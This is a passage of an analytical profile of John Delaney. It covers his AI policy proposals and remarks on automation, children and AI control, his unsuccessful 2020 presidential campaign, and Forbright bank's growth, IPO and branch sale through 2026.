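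By contrast, Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur also running for the 2020 nomination, believed that the country was already "in the third or fourth inning of automation" and that automation was causing social and economic decline. He proposed a universal basic income, while Delaney favored retraining. Retraining makes sense if new jobs replace the old ones, because workers then mostly need help moving between them, but not if there are too few new jobs to train for.

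Delaney tweeted that the idea of automation eliminating all jobs was "a complete fantasy" and that innovation always both displaces and creates jobs. That was a weak answer to Yang, because automation could do great damage without eliminating every job. The historical record is a better argument, but it mostly describes totals over long periods. New jobs can outnumber the lost ones and still go to different people in different places, and Delaney acknowledged that this had happened in manufacturing. It is also impossible to tell from the record whether a technology that takes over many kinds of mental work will leave as much for people to do as earlier machines did.

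### Children worried him more

"I think we can handle the future of work question," Delaney told Axios. He worried "much more" about technology's effect on children's ability to think freely and independently, and connected this to the crude attempts to influence voters in the 2016 election. He told Bloomberg Law about AI that could read children's emotions and use them to tailor the advertising or political messages they see.

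He compared this to the marketing of sugary cereal and cigarettes to children, and wanted rules on disclosure and truth in advertising to apply online too. His wife, April McClain Delaney, had been part of the early team at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents on media and technology, and her work there may have influenced him.

By 2023 he was blunter. He said in the podcast that none of the technology executives let their own children use "any of these things," which is surely an exaggeration, and that failing to regulate these products for everyone else's children was "immoral." More practically, he said that limits on tracking and targeting children could win votes from both parties.

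Yet his two main AI proposals, the FUTURE of AI Act and the plan he ran on in 2019, don't mention children. Both deal with privacy, which would help children along with everyone else, but they give far more space to jobs, the issue he thought the country could handle.

### The national AI strategy of 2019

Delaney's campaign plan called for a process to coordinate AI policy across federal agencies. It had four main parts, according to Vote Smart's *A National AI Strategy* (2019).

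| Area | Main proposals | How specific? |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Universal education from pre-kindergarten through two years of college or technical school; health care and other benefits not tied to an employer; more retraining | Recognizable policies, but no costs |
| National security | Stronger AI defenses; international rules to keep AI from making violence more likely | Goals only |
| Privacy | Federal standards, such as requiring consent before a phone monitors its user's facial expressions | One clear rule, but no enforcer or penalty |
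| Bias | Best practices developed with companies and nonprofits | No binding rules |

He also wanted more research, more skilled immigration, incentives for technical experts to work in government, and a crackdown on intellectual property theft. The plan included no budget figures. Its most developed ideas, on education and benefits, were large social programs that he could have defended without mentioning AI.

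In April 2019, Delaney also called on Congress or the states to pass a privacy law that would cover the data self-driving cars collect (Miller, 2019, *Ex-Rep. John Delaney, in presidential bid, links privacy legislation*).

The plan warned that 54 million workers "could be displaced by 2030" without an effective national strategy, but it gave no source. The figure almost certainly comes from the McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), which estimated that 16 million to 54 million Americans might have to change occupations by 2030, depending on how quickly automation spread.

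Delaney used only the top of that range, about a third of the workforce, which was a surprisingly alarming number for a candidate who thought people were too afraid of automation. McKinsey was also estimating how many people would need a new kind of work, not how many would end up without any, and its range didn't depend on whether the country had a national AI strategy.

### Praise and criticism

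The plan's warmest praise came from Golnar Pooya, an adviser at 7 Gate Ventures, in *The great AI debate*, an op-ed in The Hill. Pooya wrote that Delaney was the only Democratic candidate with a "fully-fledged" national AI strategy and commended his "cautious optimism."

The comparison with his rivals is fair on breadth. Pooya found that most of them supported a national plan but said little about what it would contain. But the op-ed also said Delaney's plan would "dramatically increase" government research funding, while the plan called only for investment in areas that "deserve additional funding." Senator Cory Booker had gone further on bias by cosponsoring a bill to have the Federal Trade Commission help audit large companies' algorithms.

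Cheryl Chumley, a columnist for The Washington Times (2018), argued that the AI Caucus's members were well placed to "push policy that fills their own pockets," and asked whether Delaney's proposed committee would put a fox in charge of the henhouse.

The evidence against Delaney was thin. Chumley cited $70,600 in campaign contributions from JPMorgan Chase between 2011 and 2018 and noted that the bank was making more use of AI. But JPMorgan had more obvious reasons to support Delaney, a former lender who sat on the committee that oversees banks. The sum was also small compared with the millions he raised for the 2012 race alone. In the column, Chumley didn't identify any AI investment of Delaney's or any decision he made to benefit a donor. The donations clause in his bill would have been a better target, because it raised a real conflict of interest without requiring anyone to guess at his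 motives.

### Statements since the campaign

Delaney returned to the subject in January 2022, when the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, launched a commission on AI. He led it with Mike Ferguson, a former Republican congressman from New Jersey. TechTarget's *New U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission to promote AI* reported that the commission had 11 members. They heard from 87 experts, held five field hearings and published their findings on March 9, 2023.

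The commission wanted the government to regulate AI according to risk. It recommended enforcing existing laws first and writing new ones only to fill gaps, and wanted those laws to cover uses of AI rather than particular techniques. It also called for more training and more visas for skilled workers, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber's AI Commission Report Highlights the Promise of AI* (2023).

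The Hill's *US Chamber commission says AI regulation should be 'top priority' for Congress* described the findings as "short on specifics" and noted that the Chamber often lobbies against stricter rules. Still, the findings went further than Delaney had in 2017, when he warned Congress "not [to] rush into new programs or regulations prematurely." His views seem to have moved in the same direction. In the podcast, he said that too much regulation stifles innovation, but that people had used this argument to fight even basic rules. He wanted Congress to update its antitrust laws and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

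These seem to be his last substantial public statements on AI. His comments in *Forbright Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Rich, 2026), an account of his bank's first earnings call as a public company, are about loans and deposits. Forbright's June 2026 prospectus defines "AI" in its glossary, but a company filing isn't a statement of its chairman's policy views. His wife, who now holds his old House seat, has been more active. In March 2026 she co-led a bill to protect states' power to regulate AI (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, *Rep. McClain Delaney Joins Colleagues in Introducing Legislation*, 2026).

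### Losing control of AI

Delaney has said very little about whether people could lose control of AI systems. In 2017, after Elon Musk called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization," Delaney wrote that he disagreed but that lawmakers should take the warning as a reason to study AI seriously.

He gave his fullest answer in the NPR interview, where he imagined AI-powered drones killing 10,000 people in 30 seconds. He argued that before anything like that happened, there would be "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" through programming, transparency, and rules that companies and the government would write together. He had made a similar argument to reporters that June, when he spoke of "millions of steps."

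Many chances to step in only help if people recognize the danger and act in time, and Delaney's main complaint about Congress was that it didn't understand AI and was already late. His reassurance would be more convincing if he had explained who would notice the problem and what they could do to stop it.

The FUTURE of AI Act defined artificial general intelligence as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behavior. Its committee would have advised on the development of such systems, but none of the questions the act listed was about keeping them under human control. The main challenges of AI that Delaney named for the Chamber's commission in 2023 were national security, privacy, bias and job losses, the same four subjects as in his campaign plan.

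## Why did his presidential campaign fail, and what has he done since?

Delaney was the first Democrat to enter the 2020 presidential race. He announced his run in The Washington Post on July 28, 2017, which was 920 days before the Iowa caucuses, the first contest. He withdrew three days before the caucuses, then went back to lending, this time at a bank.

### Starting two and a half years early

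Pete du Pont, a former Republican governor of Delaware, held the earlier record, having entered the 1988 race 615 days before the Iowa caucuses. Delaney beat that by ten months. Du Pont quit after the New Hampshire primary despite his early start.

Few people outside Maryland had heard of Delaney, and he hoped an early start would fix this. "Time struck me as an asset, not a liability," he told Business Insider. He expected to be the only declared Democrat for at least a year and a half, while many voters already wanted to hear from alternatives to Donald Trump.

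Delaney modeled his campaign on that of Jimmy Carter, an obscure former governor of Georgia who met voters in the early states long before the press took him seriously. Carter finished ahead of every other candidate in Iowa in 1976 and quickly became famous. But Carter had announced only 13 months before the caucuses. He also didn't have to qualify for debates before Iowa, whereas in 2019 the Democratic National Committee used polls and donor counts to decide who could take part.

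Delaney campaigned hard. He went to the Iowa State Fair with his family in August 2017 and said he had held 90 events in Iowa and New Hampshire by the end of that year. His first television advertisement ran in Iowa during the Super Bowl in February 2018, two years before the caucuses. By mid-May he had made 19 trips and 200 stops in the two states, by his count. In early 2019 he had seven offices and the support of four Democratic county chairs in Iowa, and one office in New Hampshire.

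He had much less support among national politicians. Ballotpedia's *John Delaney presidential campaign, 2020* lists only two noteworthy endorsements, from Representative Juan Vargas of California and David Trone, who endorsed Delaney the day he announced his campaign and later won Delaney's House seat.

### His pitch and his health plan

Delaney ran as a moderate who could work with Republicans. He promised to pursue only bipartisan proposals in his first 100 days and to debate Congress every three months. He told WBUR radio that Hillary Clinton's defeat had convinced him that the country needed to move toward "a post-partisan world" (quoted in Jacobson, 2019, *Who is John Delaney?*).

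His program was still substantial, with $2 trillion for infrastructure and a $4 trillion climate plan that included a carbon tax. Axios' *John Delaney on the issues, in under 500 words* (2019) also lists a $15 minimum wage and mandatory national service for young people. He had many other plans, including a national AI strategy.

Delaney disagreed most loudly with the party's left over health care. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren supported Medicare for All, which would have put everyone in one public plan and banned private insurance that duplicated it. Delaney proposed BetterCare, a public plan for everyone under 65. It would have enrolled people automatically and absorbed Medicaid, while leaving traditional Medicare in place for older people. Anyone could have declined the public plan and taken a tax credit to buy private insurance. People and employers could also have bought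 private coverage to supplement the public plan.

To help pay for this, he wanted to end the tax break for employer-provided insurance, which the campaign said cost the government more than $3.7 trillion over ten years. BetterCare would therefore have disrupted existing coverage far more than he implied when he attacked Medicare for All. In his platform, as Ballotpedia reproduces it, he called employer-sponsored insurance "outdated" and said BetterCare would replace it. Workers would have moved to the public plan unless they opted out, and employers would have lost a strong reason to offer full coverage.

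The right to opt out was still a real difference, and it made his plan easier to defend to people who distrusted a government insurer. But keeping private insurers also meant keeping some of the separate billing and administration that supporters of a single plan hoped to eliminate.

### The hospital claim

In the first debate, in Miami on June 26, 2019, Delaney argued that Medicare for All would close hospitals. He said that when asked what would have happened if all their bills the year before had been paid at Medicare's rates, "every single hospital administrator said they would close."

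Kaiser Health News and PolitiFact checked the claim together and found that it went too far. Delaney described a serious problem for some hospitals as if it applied to all of them. Medicare generally pays hospitals less than private insurers do, and often less than the care costs, so a hospital that depended on privately insured patients could have lost a lot of money. But one that treated many uninsured or Medicaid patients might have gained, because those patients often bring in even less than Medicare pays.

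### Detroit

His best-known moment came in the second debate, in Detroit on July 30, when he warned that "bad policies like Medicare for all, free everything and impossible promises" would drive away independents and reelect Trump. He compared them to the campaigns of George McGovern, Walter Mondale and Michael Dukakis, who all lost badly.

The moderators repeatedly brought him in to argue with Sanders and Warren, which gave him far more attention than his polling would have. When he said that Democrats win by running on "real solutions, not impossible promises," Warren drew long applause by answering that she didn't understand why anyone would go to all the trouble of running for president "just to talk about what we really can't do and shouldn't fight for."

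Warren's reply was effective but not quite fair, since Delaney had a plan for universal coverage and many other proposals. Still, he had introduced himself to millions of people mainly by criticizing other candidates' ideas. His fundraising rose after the debate, but his polling did not rise enough to matter.

### The debate rules

Candidates could qualify for the first two debates through either polls or donors, and Delaney qualified through polls. From September, candidates needed both, and the requirements kept rising.

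| Debate | Polls | Donors | Candidates who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July 2019 | 1% in three polls | or 65,000 | 20 each time |
| September and October | 2% in four polls | and 130,000 | 10, then 12 |
| November | 3% in four polls, or 5% in two early-state polls | and 165,000 | 10 |
| December | 4% in four polls, or 6% in two early-state polls | and 200,000 | 7 |
| January 2020 | 5% in four polls, or 7% in two early-state polls | and 225,000 | 6 |

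Delaney never got above 2 percent in a national poll. Polls in the early states also counted, so his years of campaigning in Iowa could have made up for this, but his support there was too low as well.

Donors were just as hard to find. Because the rule counted the number of donors, his own fortune was of little direct use. In March 2019 he offered to give $2 to charity for every new person who donated to his campaign.

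### Who paid for the campaign

Federal Election Commission records show that Delaney gave his campaign about $1.2 million and lent it another $25.2 million. Other individuals gave about $2.6 million over the race. If he had reached 130,000 donors with that sum, they would have given less than $20 each on average.

About 90% of the campaign's money came from Delaney himself, counting his loans in full. Jacobson reported nearly the same share through March 2019. The campaign cost him less than the loans suggest, because it repaid part of the money while he was still running. Even so, the sums were large for a man whose net worth Roll Call had put at $93 million in 2018, according to CNN.

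Tom Steyer, a former CapitalSource board member, entered the race in July 2019 and spent heavily on advertising to find donors and raise his polling. That spending got him onto the debate stage by October. His campaign eventually cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than Delaney could have afforded.

### Quitting before Iowa

Three sources close to the campaign told Axios that Delaney's senior team met with him in early July 2019 and told him to leave the race by mid-August. He stayed in for another six months. The sources were anonymous, but they correctly predicted that he would miss the September debate.

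Delaney campaigned in Muscatine and Cedar Rapids on January 30, 2020, and withdrew the next day. His campaign said he didn't want to hurt "like-minded candidates on the bubble of viability" in the caucuses. A candidate generally needed the support of 15 percent of the people at a precinct caucus to win delegates there. If 100 people came and another moderate had 13 supporters, two people standing with Delaney could have kept that candidate below the threshold.

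Delaney's stated reason for leaving was gracious, but it was probably not the main one. Iowa's rules let supporters of a candidate who fell short move to another candidate before the final count, so most of the damage from his staying in would have been avoidable. He also had no realistic chance of winning delegates. He endorsed Joe Biden in March.

### Why didn't it work?

Delaney blamed his low support on his absence from the debates, but he was already losing before he missed one. He appeared in the first two debates and failed to qualify for the third, and his advisers had reportedly given up after the first. Being left out then made a recovery nearly impossible.

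He was also little known, and Axios still listed "anonymity" as a key criticism of him two years after he announced. But other little-known candidates did better. Pete Buttigieg, the mayor of a midsize city in Indiana, was about as obscure at the start of 2019 but narrowly won the most delegates in Iowa. Andrew Yang had never held office but attracted enough small donors to qualify for debates that Delaney missed. Both gave people a reason to be excited, which Delaney couldn't do through 200 campaign stops alone.

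Delaney's tone may have hurt him more than his moderate politics. He often seemed to be arguing with the voters whose support he was asking for. Democrats may also have been reluctant to choose a moderate, and George Will, a conservative columnist who urged them to consider Delaney in November 2018, was unlikely to persuade them. But opposing Medicare for All can't have been disqualifying, because Biden also opposed it and won the nomination.

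The most convincing explanation is the crowded field, and Biden's entry mattered most. Delaney announced 21 months before Biden, but once Biden entered, Democrats who wanted a moderate could choose a former vice president whom nearly everyone knew. Those who wanted someone newer could choose Buttigieg or Senator Amy Klobuchar. Delaney's early start would have helped him more if these better-known moderates had stayed out.

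### Congressional Bank

Delaney already had a business to go back to. In 2011, while still chairman of CapitalSource, he had invested in Congressional Bank, a community bank founded in the Washington area in 2003. CNN says he bought control of the bank, while Forbright calls the deal only an investment.

Congressional Bank was small, reporting $1.1 billion in assets and $144 million in capital as of September 2019. But it had owned Alliance Partners since 2018, which gave it a reach well beyond its branches. Alliance Partners finds and manages loans for BancAlliance, a network of community banks that had more than 250 members in 2019 and now has over 400.

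Suppose a manufacturer wants to borrow $50 million. A small-town bank can't safely lend that much to one company and probably wouldn't hear about the deal. Alliance Partners can find the loan, examine the borrower, and let the small bank fund a few million dollars of it. Alliance earns fees without having to keep the whole loan.

Some accounts also credit Delaney with co-founding Alliance Partners. Forbright's prospectus names Jason Fish, Delaney's partner at CapitalSource, and Lewis Sachs, a former Treasury official, as co-founders, but does not describe Delaney as one.

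### The $369 million raise

Delaney became the bank's executive chairman in 2020 and led a sale of new shares the following year. The sale raised $369 million, according to Forbright, more than two and a half times the capital the bank had reported in 2019. MergerLinks' *A consortium of investors led a $345m funding round in Congressional Bancshares* (2021) gives a lower figure, perhaps because it left out some investors or a later part of the sale.

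The lead investors were the investment firms Centerbridge Partners, Gallatin Point Capital, Bayview Asset Management and BlackRock. Sachs had co-founded Gallatin Point, so the deal was partly among people who knew each other. Seven of the ten executive officers listed in the prospectus, including Delaney, had worked at CapitalSource, and Fish sits on the board.

Donald Cole, the bank's chief executive and a former chief financial officer of CapitalSource, expected the money to support up to $10 billion of new loans. In the announcement that Gallatin Point Capital published, Delaney also stressed the bank's loans for home solar power and energy efficiency. By 2026 the company was presenting itself to investors mainly as an online bank that lends to mid-sized companies.

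### In what sense is he the founder?

Delaney can't have founded Forbright Bank in the ordinary sense, although Forbright's prospectus states that he "founded" both the bank and its parent company. The prospectus also dates the bank to 2003 and his first investment to 2011, and two of Forbright's directors have been on the bank's board since 2003.

Delaney raised most of the money behind the present company, renamed it, and changed what it does. CNN dates the founding of Forbright, Inc. to September 2021, but the prospectus describes it as the old Congressional Bancshares, renamed in 2022. It is reasonable to call him the founder of the Forbright business that customers see today, though it would be more accurate to say that he relaunched the bank.

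Delaney is now chairman and chief executive of Forbright, Inc., and executive chairman of Forbright Bank, where Cole is chief executive. Delaney's company biography also lists him as a senior adviser to Galvanize, the investment firm that Steyer co-founded.

### Growth, and where the money comes from

Forbright's assets grew from $1.9 billion at the end of 2020 to $7.9 billion at the end of 2025, and its annual profit rose from $12.2 million to $87.9 million over the same period. More than half of that increase in profit came in 2025, as the profit for 2024 was $43.4 million, according to Srivastava (2026) in *John Delaney’s Forbright discloses higher revenue in US IPO filing*. Profit in the first quarter of 2026 was $11.6 million, about half the quarterly average for 2025. The yield on commercial loans also fell, from 8.8 percent in 2025 to 7.4 percent.

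Forbright's borrowers resemble those of Delaney's earlier companies. It lends to nursing homes and other health care businesses, finance companies, property investors, and companies owned by private equity firms. Unlike CapitalSource, which nearly ran out of willing lenders before it got a bank, Forbright had deposits to fund its loans from the start.

For a while Forbright didn't have enough deposits from ordinary customers, so it relied on wholesale funding, which is money a bank raises in bulk. At the end of 2022 this funding equaled 71 percent of its assets. In May 2024 Forbright launched an online savings account with a competitive interest rate. By March 2026 it had $3.9 billion in about 95,000 online accounts, and wholesale funding had fallen to 25 percent of assets.

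The FDIC insured 86 percent of Forbright's deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to panic, but they can still move their money to a bank with a better rate, so Forbright has to pay enough interest to keep them.

### Going public again

Forbright sold 7.9 million shares at $18 each in its IPO in June 2026. It raised $142.2 million, or $133.7 million after the underwriters' fees, and its shares trade on Nasdaq as FRBT. It was the third company Delaney had taken public.

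Investors were interested in Forbright's IPO but not eager. Renaissance Capital's *Digital bank Forbright prices IPO at the $18 low end* (2026) reported that shares were priced at $18, the bottom of the planned $18 to $20 range. The company had sought a valuation of almost $1 billion, according to Banking Exchange's *Forbright Targets Nearly $1 Billion Valuation in US IPO*.

In the second quarter, Forbright's margin between interest income and funding costs was 3.19 percent. The margin at CapitalSource's bank was 4.66 percent at the end of 2009, so Forbright has less income to cover bad loans. Its losses have been small so far. In 2025 it wrote off only 0.04 percent of its loans, or $40,000 per $100 million.

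### Selling the branches

On August 21, 2026, Forbright agreed to sell its Washington-area branches to Trustar Bank, a Virginia community bank. Forbright said the deal covered branches in Potomac and North Bethesda, a service center in McLean, and about $750 million in deposits. Trustar would pay a premium of about $19 million, or 2.5 percent of the deposits. Reosti (2026), in *D.C. area bank cuts ties with its branches for a digital future*, described the sale as a move to entirely digital banking.

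Forbright will keep its headquarters in Chevy Chase, Banking Dive reported, but little else will remain of the community bank that Delaney invested in. The deposits it is giving up were about a tenth of its total. Both banks expected to complete the sale in the fourth quarter, subject to regulators' approval. As of November 17, Forbright had not announced that the sale was complete.

Forbright's latest results, published on October 29, were good. Its *Press Releases* report third-quarter earnings of $0.41 a share and loans up 24 percent from a year earlier. Write-offs fell to 0.03 percent by the company's preferred measure. Online deposits grew by $1 billion in three months, more than enough to replace those going to Trustar. The company attributed that growth to a promotion, and it is not yet clear how many of those savers will stay once it ends.
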